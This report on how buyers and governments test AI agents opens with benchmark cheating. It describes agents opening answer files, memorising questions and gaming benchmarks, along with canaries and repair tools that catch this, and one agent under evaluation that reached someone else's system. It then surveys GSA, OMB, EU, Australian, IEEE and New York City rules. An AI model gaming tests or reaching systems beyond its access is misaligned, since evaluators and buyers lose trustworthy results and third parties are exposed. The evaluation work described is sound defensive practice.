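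Refreshing a test makes it harder to compare results over time. If last year's agent scored 80% and this year's scores 70% on new questions, the new agent may be worse or the questions may be harder. A tester can find out by running the old agent on the new questions, if the vendor still offers it. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a second set that changes. The stable set will slowly become less informative, but the gap between the two scores is useful because a model that does much better on the old questions may have memorised them.

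### Planted markers and repaired tests

Testers can catch some cheating with canaries, which are hidden random values that an agent has no legitimate reason to see. If BrokenBench's answer files contained the string "heron-58213" and an agent repeated it, the tester would know the agent had opened those files and could throw out the score.

A city can use the same trick by putting a file on an invented applicant with an unusual name in a part of the test system that the permit agent should never open. If the name turns up in a reply, the agent has access to files it shouldn't. This costs almost nothing, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the agent lacks access, because it could read the file without repeating the name. The tester also has to keep the invented names secret, so outsiders can check the method only after the test is over.

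A benchmark's creators can also ask an agent to cheat before they publish it. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest setting a budget, such as $10,000, and treating the benchmark as secure enough if the agent hasn't broken it when the money runs out. The test would need to be repeated regularly, since $10,000 will buy a better attack next year.

Wang and colleagues show that repairs can work. They used BenchJack to find and fix flaws in repeated rounds. On four benchmarks without fatal design faults, the share of tasks that an agent could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the four had none left after three rounds. But each repair creates a new version of the benchmark, so old scores can't be compared directly with new ones.

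### Repeated runs and live tests

Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend running an agent several times on each task and reporting its worst result, how much the results vary, and how often it has a serious security failure. This would have exposed the agent that resisted only 80 attacks in its tenth run.

Reporting the worst result creates a new problem, because the more often a tester runs the agent, the worse its worst result is likely to be. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of a serious failure in each run. As with an attacker's repeated attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure climbs quickly:

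| Runs | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

A vendor that ran its agent five times would probably report a clean record, and a more careful competitor that ran an identical agent 50 times would probably report a failure. A standard would have to set the number of runs, or buyers would penalise the vendor that tested more. But small testers may not be able to afford 50 runs of a long task.

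Live testing uses agents or attackers to test systems that people already use. Companies do something similar with bug bounties, paying outsiders who find and report flaws. The targets are realistic and always up to date, but Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that live tests are less safe and harder to repeat. In the Medicare breach, for example, an agent under evaluation reached somebody else's system. And nobody can rerun last month's test if the company has since changed its software.

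Public competitions on copies of real products are a compromise, because they bring in attackers who adapt while letting the organisers limit the damage. CAISI's research blog describes them as a unique way to assess how secure today's AI systems are. Scores from two competitions still aren't comparable, because one may attract better attackers or offer more prize money. A permit vendor could run a small competition on a copy of its agent with invented residents, and tell the city how many people took part, how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded.

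### Common procedures instead of common scores

Institutes have made more progress on agreeing how to test than on agreeing what score is good enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. UK AISI reports that the network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the guidance is meant for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

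The guidance covers automated tests of language models, which are easier to standardise than tests of whole products. After the network's December 2025 meeting, UK AISI said members agreed that evaluators should test AI systems as well as models, but that nobody had settled on the best way to test systems.

For whole systems, NIST standardises the steps and lets the content vary. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments. NIST chose a flexible method because AI has many uses, and each may need different measurements. Two cities could follow the same four stages and produce different tests, each suited to its own permit desk.

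CAISI wants more detailed agreement on individual benchmarks. It proposes specifying for each one what the agent may use, such as internet access, and what rules it must follow. It also encourages evaluators to publish their transcripts, or at least their settings and how they checked for cheating. Publishing this information seems the most practical remedy, because it would make existing scores easier to interpret without requiring a new test. Transcripts can reveal test questions or a vendor's methods, but evaluators can publish a sample and keep the rest hidden.

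Common procedures leave more work for the buyer. Two vendors can follow the same guidance but report scores that aren't comparable because their attackers differ in strength. The buyer then has to read the test conditions as well as the score. The city can make this easier by specifying those conditions in its request for bids. A useful result might read: "We tested version 3.2 with its email and calendar tools switched on. The attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, with 150 attempts at each of 100 tasks. We ran the whole test five times. The attacker succeeded in 9 to 17 tasks per run, and a person checked every success."

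## What do procurement rules require?

A city can write its test conditions into a request for bids, but few laws make it do so. As of December 2026, most rules that affect AI purchases either give the buyer a right to test or require a test before the system goes into use, which may be months after the buyer has signed. The European Union's rules for high-risk systems would require a test before the sale, but they don't apply yet, and in most cases the vendor would do the testing.

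### The US clause on AI purchases

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which American federal agencies buy goods and services. Its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its usual purchasing regulation before it finishes making a formal rule. Contracting officers could use the clause before that date and may also add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

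The clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it doesn't apply when a contractor uses such a model only in its internal systems.

The clause gives the government a right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on what private buyers could copy from the clause, adds that the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as the contractor has set it up for government users. The contractor must make its best efforts to supply the tools for this. This right is valuable because it covers the finished product as well as the model.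 But it comes with the contract, and the clause doesn't require anyone to test a product before the government buys it, so an agency that wants results before committing itself still has to ask for them in its request for bids.

Contractors must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes the model's output more biased or less truthful, worsens its performance, or weakens its safeguards. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found.

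The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change. Suppose an update on 1 March makes an agency's chatbot worse, and the contractor notices on 21 March and reports it on 28 March. The contractor has met its deadline, but if the chatbot handles 20,000 questions a year, it has answered almost 1,500 since the update. An agency that reran its own test questions every week would have known sooner.

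The clause comes closest to requiring pre-adoption testing when a contractor replaces a model. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. Fifteen days is enough to rerun 300 questions and grade the answers, but a two-week silent run would take nearly the whole period.

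When another company decides when the model is retired, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that took the full five business days would have left its customer 54 days to test a replacement and switch, which is enough time if the replacement is ready.

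The government can suspend use of a model at any time. If it terminates a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the value of the affected order. Contractors must also report their own material violations of the clause within 72 hours.

### What changed between the drafts

The first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much broader and would have made contracting officers put the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the March draft to the government's dispute with Anthropic. The draft would have required AI providers to accept any "lawful Government purpose", a condition Anthropic had resisted. It would also have added to contracts the "Unbiased AI Principles" of a 2025 executive order,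 which call for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

On 17 June, GSA published a second draft that covers only large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to contractors, including protection for trade secrets, a cap on decommissioning costs, and written notice with a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause.

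Industry still objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major issues with the draft, which might have excluded open-source AI. The contractors' association PSC asked for a phased timetable and less compliance work (PSC, 2026).

Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft's duties reached everyone in the supply chain, including developers with no government contract. The most practical objection came from the software industry group BSA, which said that contractors can't impose terms on the companies that develop the models. This is believable, since many of the local government vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed couldn't even find out what data their model had been trained on.

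GSA relaxed this requirement in the final version. The duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor must use its best efforts to vet them. Contractors don't have to pass down the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose code and training data anyone can inspect. The change makes the clause workable, but an agency may be entitled to information that its contractor doesn't have.

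However, GSA dropped a limit on suspension in the final version. The June draft let the government suspend a model only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems.

The revised GSA clause drops most of the "Unbiased AI Principles". Contractors must now use reasonable efforts to ensure that a model is accurate, objective and acknowledges uncertainty. They must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says the new wording leaves less opportunity for "political weaponization", though officials could still interpret it broadly.

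Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. This is a serious problem for testers, because two officers who would nearly always agree when marking an answer about a filing deadline may well disagree about whether an answer on climate policy is ideological. A contractor also can't prepare for a test without knowing what counts as failing.

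### What federal agencies must do themselves

Memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) place the duty to test mainly on agencies. In April 2025, OMB replaced the Biden administration's memoranda with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. It added M-26-04, on unbiased AI, that December. *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), from the law firm Fox Rothschild, still cited M-25-22 and M-26-04 as current policy in March 2026.

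M-25-21 has the firmest testing requirement of the three. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect the real task and assess its likely effects. An agency that can't examine the model directly must test it another way, such as by sending it questions and checking the answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. They must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

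A system that decides who gets a federal grazing permit would probably count as high-impact, while a chatbot that only explains how to apply probably would not. Even a high-impact system has to be tested only before use, not before purchase. An agency could sign a three-year contract in January and test the system in March, after losing most of its bargaining power.

M-25-22, which covers the purchase itself, encourages agencies to try out products while comparing bids, where practicable, and to write contracts that let them keep monitoring performance. M-26-04 tells agencies to obtain documents from vendors of large language models, such as a system card, and to include the unbiased AI principles in the contract. System cards are easy to obtain because developers already publish them, but they contain little information about the finished product.

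The executive branch is checking itself, and Brookings found that the public records for 2025 were incomplete, which is a poor start. Some agencies may have tested properly without recording it. Later records will be a fairer measure, because the deadline for the full set of practices came after 2025 ended.

### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must set measures and thresholds in advance, test the system against them, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for users.

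For most high-risk systems, the provider makes this assessment itself. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. In seven of them, the provider checks its own quality management, documents and design process. In the eighth, biometrics, it may do the same if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. AI used as a safety component in a product such as a lift goes through the existing checks for that product, which often involve a notified body.

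Recruitment software like the platform in the Barcelona audit would probably be high-risk, and its vendor would assess it without an outside assessor. The permit chatbot probably wouldn't be high-risk, because answering permit questions isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

A provider also has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If it breaks these rules, it can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The provider therefore has a reason to be careful, but the buyer still receives the provider's judgement of its own product.

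These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month. Until then, a European city buying a high-risk system can ask for the test results and accuracy figures in its contract, and a vendor that expects to need them in a year should be able to produce them.

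Separate rules already cover the developers of the largest general-purpose models. Since August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, attack them in tests and document the results (Mills, 2026, *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*). The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations, appoint outside experts and demand source code or model weights. These powers are much stronger than anything in the voluntary American scheme under Executive Order 14409. But they concern large-scale dangers, and a buyer can't use them to find out how well a product does its job.

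### Australia's proposal and IEEE 3119-2025

Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation resembles the EU's rules for large models more than a procurement rule. It would require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models and to report incidents to the government quickly. Mills reports that parliament had not passed it by 11 November 2026, and that neither Australia nor the EU had specified which test methods would be good enough.

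The notification duty is more promising for buyers than compulsory evaluation. A legal deadline for notifying a named recipient could prevent delays like the one after the Medicare breach. Compulsory evaluation is harder to judge because no one has settled what the evaluators would test or whether buyers would see the results.

IEEE 3119-2025 is closer to what the permit desk needs. It is a standard from IEEE, the international engineers' association, written mainly for governments buying AI and automated decision systems. It sets out a process for defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract, and monitoring it afterwards. A city could use it to decide who should ask for evidence at each stage. It doesn't supply the 300 permit questions or specify how many the chatbot must get right.

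The standard is voluntary, so a buyer that ignores it faces no penalty. It becomes binding only if a law, an internal policy or a contract makes it so.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and is one of the few testing requirements with a track record. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as the Barcelona audit. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

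Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio for a tool. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might be breaking the ordinary laws against discrimination.

Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They reported in 2024 that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Those 18 employers are the 5% that Galdón-Clavell cites.

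The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace an employer's judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool meets that description. Compliance was 100% if only 18 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many did, and neither can a jobseeker or the city, so the law's design makes its success nearly impossible to measure.

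The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and received two in two years. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters went to the wrong place.

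This is stronger evidence than the website search because two sets of reviewers examined the same companies and the more expert set found far more. However, the 17 were only "potential" because no court or tribunal had ruled on them.

The fines aren't trivial. The city can charge up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could owe:

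500 + 99 × 1,500 = $149,000

If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented figure), an employer considering only money would commission one if it saw more than about a 13% chance of paying that fine. With two complaints in two years, few employers could have thought the chance was that high. Better enforcement would probably prompt more audits than a bigger fine would.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law or knew it well, and heard that auditors also struggled with its unclear definitions and with getting data from employers and vendors. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems were, but the testers in Singapore also reported trouble getting data.

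None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer. They show that few audits were published under a rule requiring publication, but not what would have happened if most employers had complied.

### What happened with cybersecurity rules

The US Defense Department has imposed similar duties on suppliers for longer. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines that record. The department's contracts require suppliers to protect sensitive information in specified ways. At first, suppliers only had to declare that they did so.

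This wasn't enough. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many of the controls, including some of the most basic.

After that audit, the department proposed having outside assessors check suppliers before they could win a contract. The plan would have covered 221,286 companies. Suppliers complained about the burden, and Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private assessors would be deciding who could bid for government work. After 850 public comments, the department cut the number needing an outside audit to 78,085.

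The cost explains much of the resistance. The department estimated that a self-assessment cost a company about $14,300 a year and an outside assessment with certification about $37,000. For some 80,000 companies, the difference comes to:

80,000 × (37,000 − 14,300) ≈ $1.8 billion a year

That excludes the cost of the security measures themselves.

Many suppliers' declarations were still wrong in 2022. In a survey of 300 defence suppliers that year, 70% claimed to comply, based on their own assessments, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. At least four in five of the claims were therefore false, even if every supplier that met the requirements had claimed to comply.

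Schoemaker concludes that the government should audit AI suppliers only where the risk is high, and should make the final decision itself. He points to the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which an outside firm assesses one product and writes a report, and the government decides whether to accept it. He expects this to suit AI, because one product is easier to assess than a whole company's practices. That seems right for a first purchase, but an AI product may change several times a year, and each change would make the report less reliable.

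He also found that the government wasn't ready to enforce its rules. The security requirements became mandatory by 2017, but the Defense Department didn't formally require training for its staff until 2020. Similarly, a contracting officer who has the right to test a chatbot under the GSA clause may have no test questions and nobody to grade the answers.

A false claim about AI may be harder to expose than one about security. A security auditor can check whether a company requires a second password, and the answer is usually yes or no, but whether a chatbot is accurate enough depends on the task. Schoemaker also shows that outside checks reveal false declarations, but not that companies with a certificate suffer fewer attacks.

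### Contracts where no rule applies

An American city buying a permit chatbot would probably fall outside all of these rules, so any requirements would have to come from its contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

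These figures suggest that a city that copies a neighbour's contract is unlikely to find much about AI in it. They don't show how many of the contracts lacked a right to test, because they count provisions, and a single well-written sentence can give a buyer that right.

One state often negotiates an agreement that other governments can use without running their own competition. Weak terms therefore spread widely, and so would a testing right if a state added one. The Federation of American Scientists proposes standard clauses and closer review of riskier purchases. It also proposes requiring vendors to provide fact sheets to win or renew a contract, which would make something like the GovAI Coalition's voluntary form compulsory.

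The city could take three terms from the GSA clause: a right to test the product as delivered, notice of harmful changes, and time to try a new model before the old one disappears. It should also require a test before signing, which GSA left out.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must test or report | When | What failure can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Contractors selling language-model products through GSA contracts | Report harmful changes; allow government tests | Within seven days of identifying a change; tests during the contract | Suspension or termination |
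| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Test high-impact AI | Before use | The agency must stop using it, unless it grants a waiver |
| OMB M-25-22 | US federal agencies | Try out products on offer, where practicable | While comparing bids | No set penalty |
| OMB M-26-04 | US federal agencies, and their vendors through contracts | Obtain or supply documents on language models | During the purchase | Termination of the contract |
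| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Test the system and assess its conformity, usually without an outsider | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developers | Evaluate and attack the model; document the results | Since August 2025 | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Australian proposal | Frontier AI companies | Allow independent evaluation; report incidents | Not yet law | Not yet settled |
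| IEEE 3119-2025 | Buyers that choose to adopt it | Evaluate the vendor and the product | During the purchase | Nothing, unless a policy or contract provides for it |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Commission a bias audit and publish a summary | Within the year before use | Up to $1,500 per violation |
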